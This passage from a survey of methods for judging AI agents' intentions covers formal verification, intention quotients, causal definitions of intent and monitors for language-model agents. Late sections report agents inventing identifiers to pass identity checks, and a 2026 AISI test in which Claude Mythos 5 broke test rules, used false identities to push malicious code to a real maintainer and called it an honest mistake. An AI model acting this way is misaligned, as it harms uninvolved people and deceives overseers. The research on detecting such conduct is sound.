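ETHAN's choice is only as good as the labels on its plans. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each case. If a real planner missed the people in the field, it would label that site only for low flying. The aircraft would then land among the people, even though the least-bad-option property would still hold.

Dennis and Fisher's 2018 survey found this weakness in several systems whose developers had concentrated on the ethical reasoning and either gathered evidence about the situation in very simple ways or supplied it ready-made. A simulation can predict collisions but can't establish whether an action threatens someone's freedom to decide for themselves, and it may miss threats to privacy within a family. Dennis and Fisher propose giving each concern its own component for gathering evidence and having a separate arbiter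 choose the action. Engineers could then test each source of labels separately.

### Whether the policy is right

Dennis and Fisher argue that the people affected could not settle the matter by reading the policy and approving it. In the smart home example, every line of the model looked reasonable, and they think many people would have missed that it prevented an evacuation.

They recommend checking two kinds of property. One is whether the program follows its ethical theory correctly. The robots in the study by Bremner and colleagues followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which served only as a familiar test case. AJPF showed that the robot selected a task that broke the third law (protect itself) only if every other task broke the first (protect humans) or the second (obey humans).

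The other kind of property tests the theory itself, using situations in which people agree on the right answer. The smart home must always evacuate in a fire, day or night. For the aircraft, Dennis and Fisher added an empty field to the three landing sites and checked every combination of available sites. They confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it can't use the empty field. This version used four broad principles, covering people, animals, the aircraft and property. Landing on the road or the power lines violates only the property principle, so the policy no longer ranks the road above the power lines.

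Such tests can't settle dilemmas that people disagree about. Dennis and Fisher present their two categories as a first step and ask other researchers to work out more systematically what to check.

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using ranked rules throughout an AI system's development, including its training. Their C program compares actions much as ETHAN does. Protection of life has priority 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40, so the program chooses lying to an attacker over revealing where the intended victim is. Nobody has to write a special exception for such lies, and the program still records that the lie violated truthfulness. If two actions tie at every level, the program reports the tie so that a person can decide.

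Drechsler and Plump have demonstrated only the comparison of actions, using small examples in which they specified by hand which rules each action breaks. They haven't yet used it to train a model. They emphasise that any proof would be relative to the chosen rules and the system's model of the world.

Their program also has "hard" rules, which take precedence over all the priorities. In the example policy, the rule against discrimination is hard but the protection of life is not, so the program would let someone die if the only way to save them involved discrimination. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the hard rule with a choice between discrimination and a minor inconvenience, where this problem doesn't arise. Testing the program on a choice between discrimination and a death would reveal the problem, but proving that it obeys its policy would not.

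## Judging the intentions of a learned policy

A learned policy may have no written goals or rankings, unlike the unmanned aircraft, the care robot and the smart home. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Engineers often produce one by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its rule to earn more of a numerical reward. The policy might be a neural network that turns a rover's camera image into a steering angle. An engineer could read every number in that network without finding an entry for "reach Waypoint C", so a model checker such as AJPF would have no goal to look up.

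The reward shows what the engineers encouraged, but the policy may have learned a different aim that earned the same reward during training. Many policies are also "model-free", which means that they react to a situation without predicting what their actions will cause. Legal definitions of intent are hard to apply to such policies because they usually require foresight. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that law and psychology still allow for intent in a model-free agent, as long as people consider its whole policy and the environment in which it learned that policy.

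Researchers therefore try to infer a policy's intentions from what it does. One method compares the policy with the most and least harmful policies the agent could have followed. The other uses the test from Bob's garage fire to check whether the agent would still have a reason to act as it did if the harm were going to happen anyway.

### The intention quotient

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) develops the comparison for use after an accident. It models the agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The state must include everything the agent can use in its decision. The agent is a policy π that picks one action for each state. The event under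 investigation, such as a collision, is a set of states.

A probabilistic model checker can then calculate three probabilities for each state s. P_π(s) is the probability that the agent will reach the event if it follows its own policy. P_max(s) and P_min(s) are the highest and lowest probabilities that any permitted policy could achieve. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the difference between these two the scope of agency:

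σ(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s)

If σ is close to 0, the agent can hardly influence whether the event happens. The intention quotient shows where the agent's own policy falls between the two extremes:

ρ(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s))

The quotient is 1 when the agent makes the event as likely as it can, and 0 when it makes the event as unlikely as it can. The scope of agency for a whole run is the average over its states. The quotient for the run is a weighted average, Σσ(s)ρ(s) / Σσ(s), so states in which the agent had more influence count for more.

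Suppose a rover with a learned policy comes to a fork on its way to Waypoint C. It can take an aisle, where it can't hit anything, or a gap between two drums. In the gap it can drive at low, medium or full speed, with a probability of striking a drum of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, respectively. At the fork, the highest probability it can choose (P_max) is 0.9, in the gap at full speed, and the lowest (P_min) is 0, in the aisle, so the scope of agency is 0.9. In the gap, P_min is 0.1, so the scope is 0.8. Once the rover has struck a drum, it can't change that, so the scope is 0. The average over these three states is 0.57.

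The table compares three rovers that all took the gap and struck a drum.

| Speed in the gap | Quotient at the fork | Quotient in the gap | Quotient for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 | 0/0.8 = 0 | 0.06 |
| Medium | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 | 0.53 |
| Full | 0.9/0.9 = 1 | 0.8/0.8 = 1 | 1 |

Cano Córdoba and colleagues use three thresholds to reach verdicts from such numbers. In their experiments, they reach no verdict if the scope of agency is below 0.5. Otherwise, a quotient of 0.75 or more is evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. By these thresholds, the slow rover behaved non-intentionally, the fast one intentionally, and the evidence about the third is insufficient.

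These results depend on which alternative policies the analyst allows. If the rover could also stop in the gap, P_min there would fall to 0 and the slow rover's quotient would rise from 0.06 to 0.11. A car can almost always avoid a collision by not moving, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that are unreasonably slow.

### The pedestrian study

One test of the method used a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a crossing. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and part of the road is slippery, so braking and accelerating may have no effect there. The car travels at up to 5 metres per second along a 60-metre street, and at each step it brakes, accelerates or coasts. The pedestrian moves at random, but tends to use the crossing and avoid the car. The model has about 120,000 states. The permitted policies stop the car only when a pedestrian is within 15 metres.

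The printed definition of a collision covers every state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other either along the street or across it. That would include a pedestrian at the far end of the street, so the definition presumably should require both distances to be within 5 metres.

For the original collision, the quotient was 0.73 and the scope of agency only 0.18. The car had behaved almost as if it wanted to hit the pedestrian, but on that road it could have done little to change the outcome, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues reached no verdict. They then generated similar scenarios in batches of five. The car and the pedestrian moved as before and still collided, but the slippery stretch, how slippery it was, the pedestrian's caution and the car's view could change. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

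| Runs analysed | Quotient | Scope of agency | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 s |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 s |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 s |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 s |

After 21 runs, both numbers had reached their thresholds and the verdict was intentional behaviour. The quotient had passed 0.75 with the first batch, so the later batches were needed only to raise the scope of agency, which rose because the new scenarios included drier roads and clearer views. The verdict on the original collision therefore rests largely on how the same policy would behave where the car has more control. This is reasonable if the question is how the car generally drives, but it is weaker evidence about what happened on the slippery road. Stopping as soon as the numbers cross their thresholds also makes a verdict more likely, particularly for an agent close to a threshold.

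Cano Córdoba and colleagues compared this car with two others in the same scenario. They didn't describe how they had designed the three cars, but Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), does.

| Design of the car | Runs analysed | Quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
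| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | None |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The verdicts match the designs. However, Cano Córdoba wrote the policies by hand, so the study shows that the method can distinguish three known drivers, but not yet that it works on learned policies. Cano Córdoba leaves reinforcement-learning agents to future work and notes that a fuller validation would compare the quotients with people's judgements of what each car intended.

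### Refinements in the 2025 thesis

An agent that intends an event won't always do everything possible to bring it about. Cano Córdoba explains that its training may have ended too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in a model that differs slightly from the one the analyst uses, so the upper threshold is below 1. Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds in the pedestrian study reasonable but arbitrary and recommends that everyone involved agree on them beforehand. A criminal court, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, would need stricter thresholds than a civil court.

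An analyst can also study a policy without waiting for an accident, by averaging over all the states close to the harmful ones. For a car that might drive into a wall, these are the states with a wall nearby. The same calculation works for avoidance. If the quotient for reaching an event is ρ, the quotient for avoiding it is 1 − ρ, and the scope of agency is the same.

The thesis adds a measure of commitment, based on Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. An agent is committed to an event if, from some point in the run onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the event is still achievable and not yet practically certain. Any agent whose run ends in the event meets this definition as written, because the analyst can choose the last state as the starting point, where the event is already certain. The definition would need to require a starting point some way before the event.

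Cano Córdoba reads a mid-range quotient as a sign of recklessness or negligence, since a reckless driver doesn't adapt to the pedestrian, while a hostile one waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable. But a faulty agent can get a high quotient too. In the thesis's example, a car misreads speed-limit signs for 30 as 80. It speeds only in slow areas, so it appears to be breaking the limit on purpose when it is trying to obey the signs. Cano Córdoba argues that the finding is still useful for accountability, because other road users face the same danger either way. But the misreading is crucial to judging whether the machine knowingly chose harm.

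### Asking whether the agent still has a reason

The alternative method is based on causes and reasons. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes the world as a set of variables linked by equations. The agent has its own probabilities and a utility function, which scores each outcome by how good it is for the agent. Roughly, an agent intends its action to affect something if it would have acted differently had the action not affected that thing.

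This simple version fails when an agent has more than one reason. Suppose that a bomber wants both of two diners dead and values each death at 50 units. If one diner were going to die anyway, the bomber would still plant the bomb for the sake of the other, so the test would imply that the bomber intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of variables. An agent intends to affect a variable by doing a if the variable belongs to some set Y for which

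EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with Y fixed as a would leave it)

and no smaller part of Y meets this condition. EU is expected utility, and the maximum is over a "reference set" of alternative actions a′. With both deaths fixed, doing nothing is as good as planting the bomb, so the bomber intends both. The rule about smaller parts keeps out side effects that the bomber doesn't care about.

The choice of reference set can change what counts as intended. In one example, a philanthropist can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, fund another that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 unit, and running either programme costs 1. The philanthropist picks the first, for a total of 8. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, switching to the other programme would yield 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Fixing the schools alone is enough to remove the reason for the choice,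 so the definition implies that the philanthropist doesn't intend to support the clinics. If doing nothing is the only alternative in the reference set, both the schools and the clinics have to be fixed to remove that reason, so the philanthropist intends to support both. The problem is worse when the reference set includes an equally good alternative. If an assassin has two equally good rifles and the reference set includes using the other one, the condition already holds with nothing fixed, so the definition implies that the assassin intends nothing.

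The choice of variables also affects which outcomes count as intended. In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the person and for the person's death, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If the model has a single variable for both, they intend the death. In the same way, an engineer who modelled "strikes a drum" and "damages a drum" separately could conclude that the rover didn't intend the damage.

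Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner identify the outcome an agent intends, as well as the variable, by picking the best outcome that the agent considers possible. This works for the robot surgeon, which intends survival rather than death. Ward and colleagues show that it fails for a recommender system that earns a reward when a viewer watches. Suppose that the viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which earns the system its highest reward, and that the system's recommendations don't affect whether this happens. The definition then implies that the system intends the viewer to fall asleep, which it can't influence, and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that is its reason for recommending anything.

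### The causal definition

Ward and colleagues build their own definition in three steps:

1. An agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent.
2. If the agent has several reasons, the outcome must belong to a set that passes this test as a whole, with no smaller set passing.
3. The agent intends outcomes only in particular settings, where a setting covers everything that chance decides, such as what the viewer likes. The set of settings must also be as small as possible.

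In symbols, if π is the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative, the main condition is

EU(π) ≤ EU(π̂, with Y fixed as under π in the settings W)

where Y is the set of outcome variables. For example, half of the recommender's viewers prefer comedy and half prefer drama. They watch anything that matches their preference or is addictive, and the system earns 1 unit each time someone watches. If it shows everyone addictive content, it earns 1 on average. If it showed everyone comedy, it would earn 0.5, because the drama lovers wouldn't watch. Guaranteeing that the drama lovers watch would raise this to 1, so the system intends to make them watch. The comedy lovers would have watched anyway, so this comparison leaves them out, and a comparison with showing everyone drama brings them in. No comparison brings in sleeping viewers, since no policy changes what they do.

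Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent can't intentionally cause something that it believes would happen whatever it did.

They also prove a criterion that an engineer can check on a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it directly affects. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If damage to a drum has no effect on the rover's utility, the rover can't intend the damage. A path makes intent possible but not certain. For every diagram with such a path, there are some equations and probabilities under which the agent does intend the outcome.

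### When behaviour reveals the agent's reasons

The definition so far depends on the agent's own model and utility function, which nobody can read from a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which the analyst changes the world so that the outcome is guaranteed and observes whether the agent changes its policy. If the agent does, and no smaller change to the world has the same effect, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome.

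The two versions agree when the agent meets two conditions. It must be robustly optimal, meaning that it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility however the analyst changes the world. It must also keep its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative.

To prove this, first suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ once the outcome is guaranteed. An optimal agent wouldn't switch to something worse, so π̂ must now be at least as good as π, which is the main condition of the definition. In the other direction, suppose guaranteeing the outcome makes π̂ at least as good as π. If π̂ is better, an optimal agent switches. If the two are equally good, it switches because of the second condition.

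No learned policy is optimal under every possible change. Ward and colleagues rely partly on a result by Richens and Everitt that an agent which adapts well enough to changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends work of this kind to agents that see only part of their environment and to environments that involve chance. These results make it more plausible that a capable agent has a model of its environment, but they don't show which aims it uses the model to pursue.

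### The CoinRun and GPT-4 tests

Ward and colleagues first applied the behavioural version to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on this version and then put the coin directly in front of it. The agent still ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin hadn't changed its policy, so the agent did not intend to get the coin, although it had been rewarded for doing so. Another agent, trained with coins in many different places, changed its route when the coin moved, so it did intend to get the coin.

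A full test would have to check every combination of outcomes, and the number of combinations doubles with each added outcome. Ward and colleagues accept that such a test is infeasible. Their result shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the end.

Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek help. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead. When they told it that the user would say "banana"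 only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey", so the test detected intended means as well as ends.

The test went wrong when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Because guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, a naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

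Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have recognised them from the start, but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4. They think teaching the user could count as intentional in the second case. Under either explanation, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome and also named an explosive. An engineer could test the effect of the name with a third prompt that mentions C-4 but not what the user knows. If GPT-4 refused that too, the name would be enough to explain the refusal.

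### A rover in a hurry

In these examples, the analysts mostly asked about outcomes the agent might have wanted. But harm is often a side effect, and in those cases the two methods give different answers.

Suppose engineers reward the rover only for reaching Waypoint C quickly, and striking a drum doesn't slow it down. It learns to drive through the gap at full speed, which takes one minute, while the aisle takes three. Its quotient for striking a drum is 1 and its scope of agency is 0.57, so the method classifies the behaviour as intentional. A hostile rover rewarded only for striking drums would choose the same route and speed, and would get the same numbers. Adjusting the thresholds can't separate the two, because the quotient depends only on the policy and the Markov decision process.

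An agent with perfect knowledge that intends a collision will make it as likely as possible, but an agent may also do this for another reason. The hurried rover also shows that recklessness doesn't always produce a middling quotient. The car that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53 because its driving had little to do with where the pedestrian was, whereas the rover's quickest route happens to be the most harmful one.

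The causal definition distinguishes the two rovers. If the drum were going to be struck anyway, the hurried rover would still prefer the one-minute gap to the three-minute aisle, so it doesn't intend the damage. The hostile rover would no longer have a reason to prefer the gap, which means it does intend the damage.

To find this out from behaviour, an engineer has to choose the change carefully. One option is to put an already damaged drum in the gap and see whether the rover still goes there. If the drum has fallen over and blocks the way, the hurried rover will take the aisle too, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that it was after the drum. If the damage is on the far side, where the rover's camera can't detect it, the hostile rover will drive at the drum as usual and appear innocent. It may do the same if it never encountered a damaged drum in training. Retraining the rover in the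 changed store would avoid these last two problems, but it would test what the training encourages, not the policy already in service.

Even if the hurried rover didn't directly intend the damage, it isn't necessarily safe, because it may have intended the damage obliquely. The quotient is the more useful warning in this case because it shows that the rover could have avoided the harm and did nothing to avoid it. Neither method establishes whether the rover foresaw anything.

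### Why the results are evidence and not proof

The quotient and the behavioural test both depend on a model that the analyst supplies. If the model of the pedestrian accident left out the slippery road, the collision would look easier to avoid than it was, and the scope of agency would be too high. The analyst also has to express the agent as a policy over the model's states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that doing this for a neural network would require an efficient way to translate its behaviour from samples, which they don't provide. They claim only incomplete evidence of intentional behaviour, partly because their method has no access to the agent's beliefs.

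Better observation of the same behaviour can't always reveal those beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. They ask which treatment it would prefer for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The table gives the chance of success under two models the system might have learned.

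| Situation | Treatment | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present patients | A | 40% | 40% |
| Present patients | B | 60% | 60% |
| Blood pressure fixed by a second drug | A | 20% | 80% |
| Blood pressure fixed by a second drug | B | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything an observer could measure among the present patients, including how often each result occurs at each level of blood pressure. But a system with Model 1 would give the new patients treatment B and a system with Model 2 would give them treatment A, so nobody could tell in advance which treatment a system would give.

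Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out at least one decision in a new situation, which is more likely if the new condition was already common in the data. They also show that behaviour alone can't establish how harmful a system believes its decisions to be. This is consistent with the equivalence that Ward and colleagues proved, because their proof assumes that the analyst can see how the agent responds to every relevant change. Real tests cover only a few changes, so they fall between the two results.

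A low score may also reflect a lack of skill. An agent that wanted to hit a pedestrian but drove badly could have a low intention quotient. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the same problem in tasks such as building towers from blocks. It compares a model's performance with what the model could have achieved by fully using its own abilities. A score of 1 means that the model used them fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A model that measures blocks badly can therefore score 1 without building the best tower. To apply this method to harm, an engineer would first need to measure how well the agent could cause the harm if it tried.

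Task difficulty can affect measurements of an agent's intention. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language-model agents in grid mazes made a smaller share of optimal moves as the grids became larger and had more obstacles, although the task was still to reach the goal. Someone who measured intention only by closeness to the optimal policy would conclude that the agents wanted to reach the goal less in the harder mazes.

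Other proposals rely on broader signs of purposeful behaviour. In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) propose scoring AI systems from 0 to 4 for purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, then averaging the scores. They haven't yet tested the scale, and they warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use. Even if the scale works, a high average would indicate that a system pursues goals in an organised way, but not whether harm is one of them.

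## Judging the intentions of language-model agents

A language-model agent consists of a language model, which is a neural network trained to produce text, and ordinary software that lets the model act. The software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model's output calls a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text, and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or reaches a limit.

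The model checker AJPF can verify an agent program because the program keeps its intentions in a known place, chooses by a discrete procedure, and receives a finite list of inputs. A language-model agent has none of these properties. It may write "I will check the log files first", but its next action doesn't have to follow from that, and it may pursue an aim that it never writes down. It also has no plans with guards that are either true or false. The language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same situation can lead to different actions.

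The satellite agent could receive 31 specific beliefs from its abstraction engine, whereas a language-model agent can receive any web page or email. A model can read only so much text at once, so the number of possible inputs is finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different texts of 1,000 tokens.

### What formal tools check

Researchers have therefore turned to checking what these agents do. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for them. They define a plan as a finite sequence of actions, mostly tool calls, and a safety property as a temporal-logic formula about those actions and the states in which they occur. For example, the rule that an agent must confirm a user's identity before opening their records could be written

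□(open_records ⇒ identity_confirmed)

Unlike the formulas for the rover and the satellite, this one contains no B for beliefs and no I for intentions.

The table gives some of the results that Dantas and colleagues collected.

| Tool or method | What it checks | Reported result | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentProof | The map of steps an agent can take, before anyone deploys it | Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval | Takes under a second for up to 5,000 steps, but only if developers fix the steps in advance |
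| Model checking of written plans | Whether a plan follows a rule | GPT-5 scored 96.3% on F1, which combines missed violations and false alarms | Nobody confirmed that the formal models matched the plans |
| AgentSpec | Each action, just before the agent takes it | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents | Takes milliseconds per rule, but someone has to write the rules |
| Agent-C | The order of tool calls, while the model is writing them | Raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% | Has achieved this only in closed domains |
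| ProbGuard | The probability that a run will become unsafe | Reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65% | Gives warnings, not guarantees |

AgentVerify, another system in the review, assumes the language model might return anything and checks the software around it. AJPF's environment model treats sensors in much the same way. AgentVerify's results have the advantage of holding whatever the model writes, but for the same reason they don't explain its output.

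The other tools have the same limitation. If a monitor blocks a coding agent from deleting a log file, the monitor's record would be the same whether the agent was trying to clear disk space or hide a mistake. An agent can also pursue a harmful aim through individually permitted steps, such as opening an account, proposing a change to a program and writing to its maintainer.

Blocking an action also does not remove whatever led the agent to try it. In one study of agents that handle customer transactions, monitors stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past identity checks, and others found a different unsafe route. If each unsafe attempt had an independent 6% chance of getting through, an agent that made ten attempts would have a 46% chance of succeeding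 at least once.

Dantas and colleagues call this loss of useful work the "verifier tax". The loss may depend on the method. Agent-C steers the model towards a permitted tool call instead of just refusing the forbidden one, and GPT-5's usefulness score rose from 66.1% to 70.6% with it. Each finding comes from a single study. Dantas and colleagues give their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims.

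Scale is a further problem. The verified systems in the review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task can take hundreds. Most agents also decide their next steps as they go, so there is no complete plan to check beforehand.

### Translating rules into logic

Most safety rules are in ordinary language and have to be turned into formulas, a job researchers often give to a language model. On a benchmark called Planetarium, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best model trained specifically for the task got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

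About 71% of GPT-4o's translations were therefore well formed but wrong. A verification tool would accept them, and any proof based on them would concern a different problem than the one the user described. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the benchmark does not test safety rules, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would mistranslate a safety rule. But well-formed translations with the wrong meaning also appear in work on temporal logic. Models produce valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but no study in the review reports a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

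Some tools prompt the user to clarify ambiguous wording or break a long requirement into shorter parts. Dantas and colleagues find that these steps reduce errors but don't eliminate them.

Even a correct translation can leave the hardest judgement undone. "Do not attack systems outside the test network" might become

□(attack(x) ⇒ inside(x))

For each x, something has to determine whether x is inside the network and whether the agent's action counts as an attack. A satellite has a short list of commands, but an agent with a command line can type anything. If a second language model classifies the actions and targets, the formula depends on that model's classifications, much as the cruise-control proof depended on the formula behind `safe`.

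### A language model inside a BDI agent

Another approach is to give the language model a limited role in a structure that engineers can inspect. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) maps the three parts of a BDI agent onto a modern system. Beliefs become the agent's memory and its record of the world, desires become goals and constraints, and intentions become active plans and queued tool calls. The language model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but separate software uses explicit rules to decide whether to adopt, continue or drop them.

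Nowaczyk illustrates this with an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of autonomous vehicles. When one vehicle reports overheating, the agent handles it as follows:

1. The language model suggests a cause, such as recent fast charging in hot weather, and drafts a plan to get more detailed temperature data, run a simulation and reduce the vehicle's power if the risk is too high.
2. A verifier checks that the suggested cause is plausible and that the agent may use the tools in the plan.
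3. A gateway checks the details of each tool call and runs the simulation.
4. If the predicted risk exceeds a set limit, a supervisor authorises the power reduction, which operators can reverse. If any check fails, the agent does nothing and alerts a person.

Engineers could verify much of this with the methods used for other BDI agents. They could require, for instance, that the agent intends to reduce power only if it believes that the simulation showed a high risk:

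□(I reduce_power ⇒ B high_risk)

The language model would become part of the environment and could propose any plan that fits the permitted format. If the format allows only a limited set of proposals, a model checker can try them all.

The check would cover which plans the agent adopts, but not why the language model proposed them. Suppose the model drafts a plan to reduce power and adds the stated purpose "protect the battery". The software stores that purpose as an intention that anyone can read. But the model may have proposed the plan because operators rewarded cautious proposals during training, and it would have written the same purpose either way. An engineer can test whether the stored purpose influences the model's later proposals or only labels the plan by changing it to another purpose and seeing whether those proposals change.

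Beliefs written by the model create a more serious problem. Suppose that an agent has to satisfy

□(B real(target) ⇒ ¬I attack(target))

which forbids it to intend an attack on anything it believes to be real. If the language model can write the belief that the target is simulated, the condition is never true and the agent may attack. The proof would still be valid. Gwendolen's labels, which distinguish beliefs that come from sensors from those the program adds itself, suggest a partial remedy. Nowaczyk similarly recommends recording where each item in memory came from. The rule could then require independent evidence that a target is simulated before the agent may act, so that the model's own conclusion would not be enough.

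### The July 2026 test

This belief was central to a real case. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well agents could carry out cyberattacks on simulated networks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*.

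AISI had deliberately left the agents connected to the internet and switched off some of their safety filters. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs across seven models, agents took 19 actions on the real internet that the test did not permit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

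In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. It then guessed that the simulated network used software from a public project, and tried to get malicious code into that project. The maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 used false identities to press for approval. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, it described the problem as an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no actual harm.

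In some of the challenges, the instructions also mistakenly put the network that the agent needed off limits. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 such runs. The ban was in the model's instructions, so these runs are fairly direct evidence that it knowingly broke a rule. They are weaker evidence that it knowingly caused harm, because the forbidden network was part of the exercise.

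In August, AISI did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). On 23 October, AISI (2026) published a further study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

The October study replayed the situation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes the design:

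1. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far. Agents on long tasks often work from such summaries, because the full record becomes too long for the model to read.
2. In some replays, they let the model continue with the task. In others, they asked it whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful.
3. They repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test.
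4. They read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, and separately asked it whether the target was real.

The edits did not lower the attack rate. The model often agreed that the attack would be harmful when the researchers asked about harm. But when they let it continue, it often concluded falsely that the target was simulated, without considering the harm. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it carry on with its approach.

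Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays and that three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The 83% applies only to that point, when the agent had already failed by permitted means. In the original test, Mythos 5 took unpermitted actions in 21% of its runs.

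According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic rated the case about as serious as one it had described in September, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. In Anthropic's account of the September cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A false belief was easier to excuse there than in AISI's edited replays, where the summary stated the truth.

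Newer models behaved much better in both studies, but XenoSpectrum notes that the two organisations explain this differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. If that is why they were cautious, the lower attack rates show how these models behave when they think someone is watching, which is poor evidence of their aims elsewhere. The problem also isn't confined to one company, since AISI reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

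### Which kinds of intent the evidence supports

The evidence is strongest for the claim that Mythos 5 directly intended to get its code accepted, as a means of retrieving the data. Its behaviour fits the roles Bratman gives to intention. It worked out how to get the code approved, kept track of whether it was succeeding, and tried again after a setback. Using the causal definition of Ward and colleagues, researchers could test this further by giving the agent the protected data halfway through the attack. If it then stopped, the attack had been only a means of getting the data.

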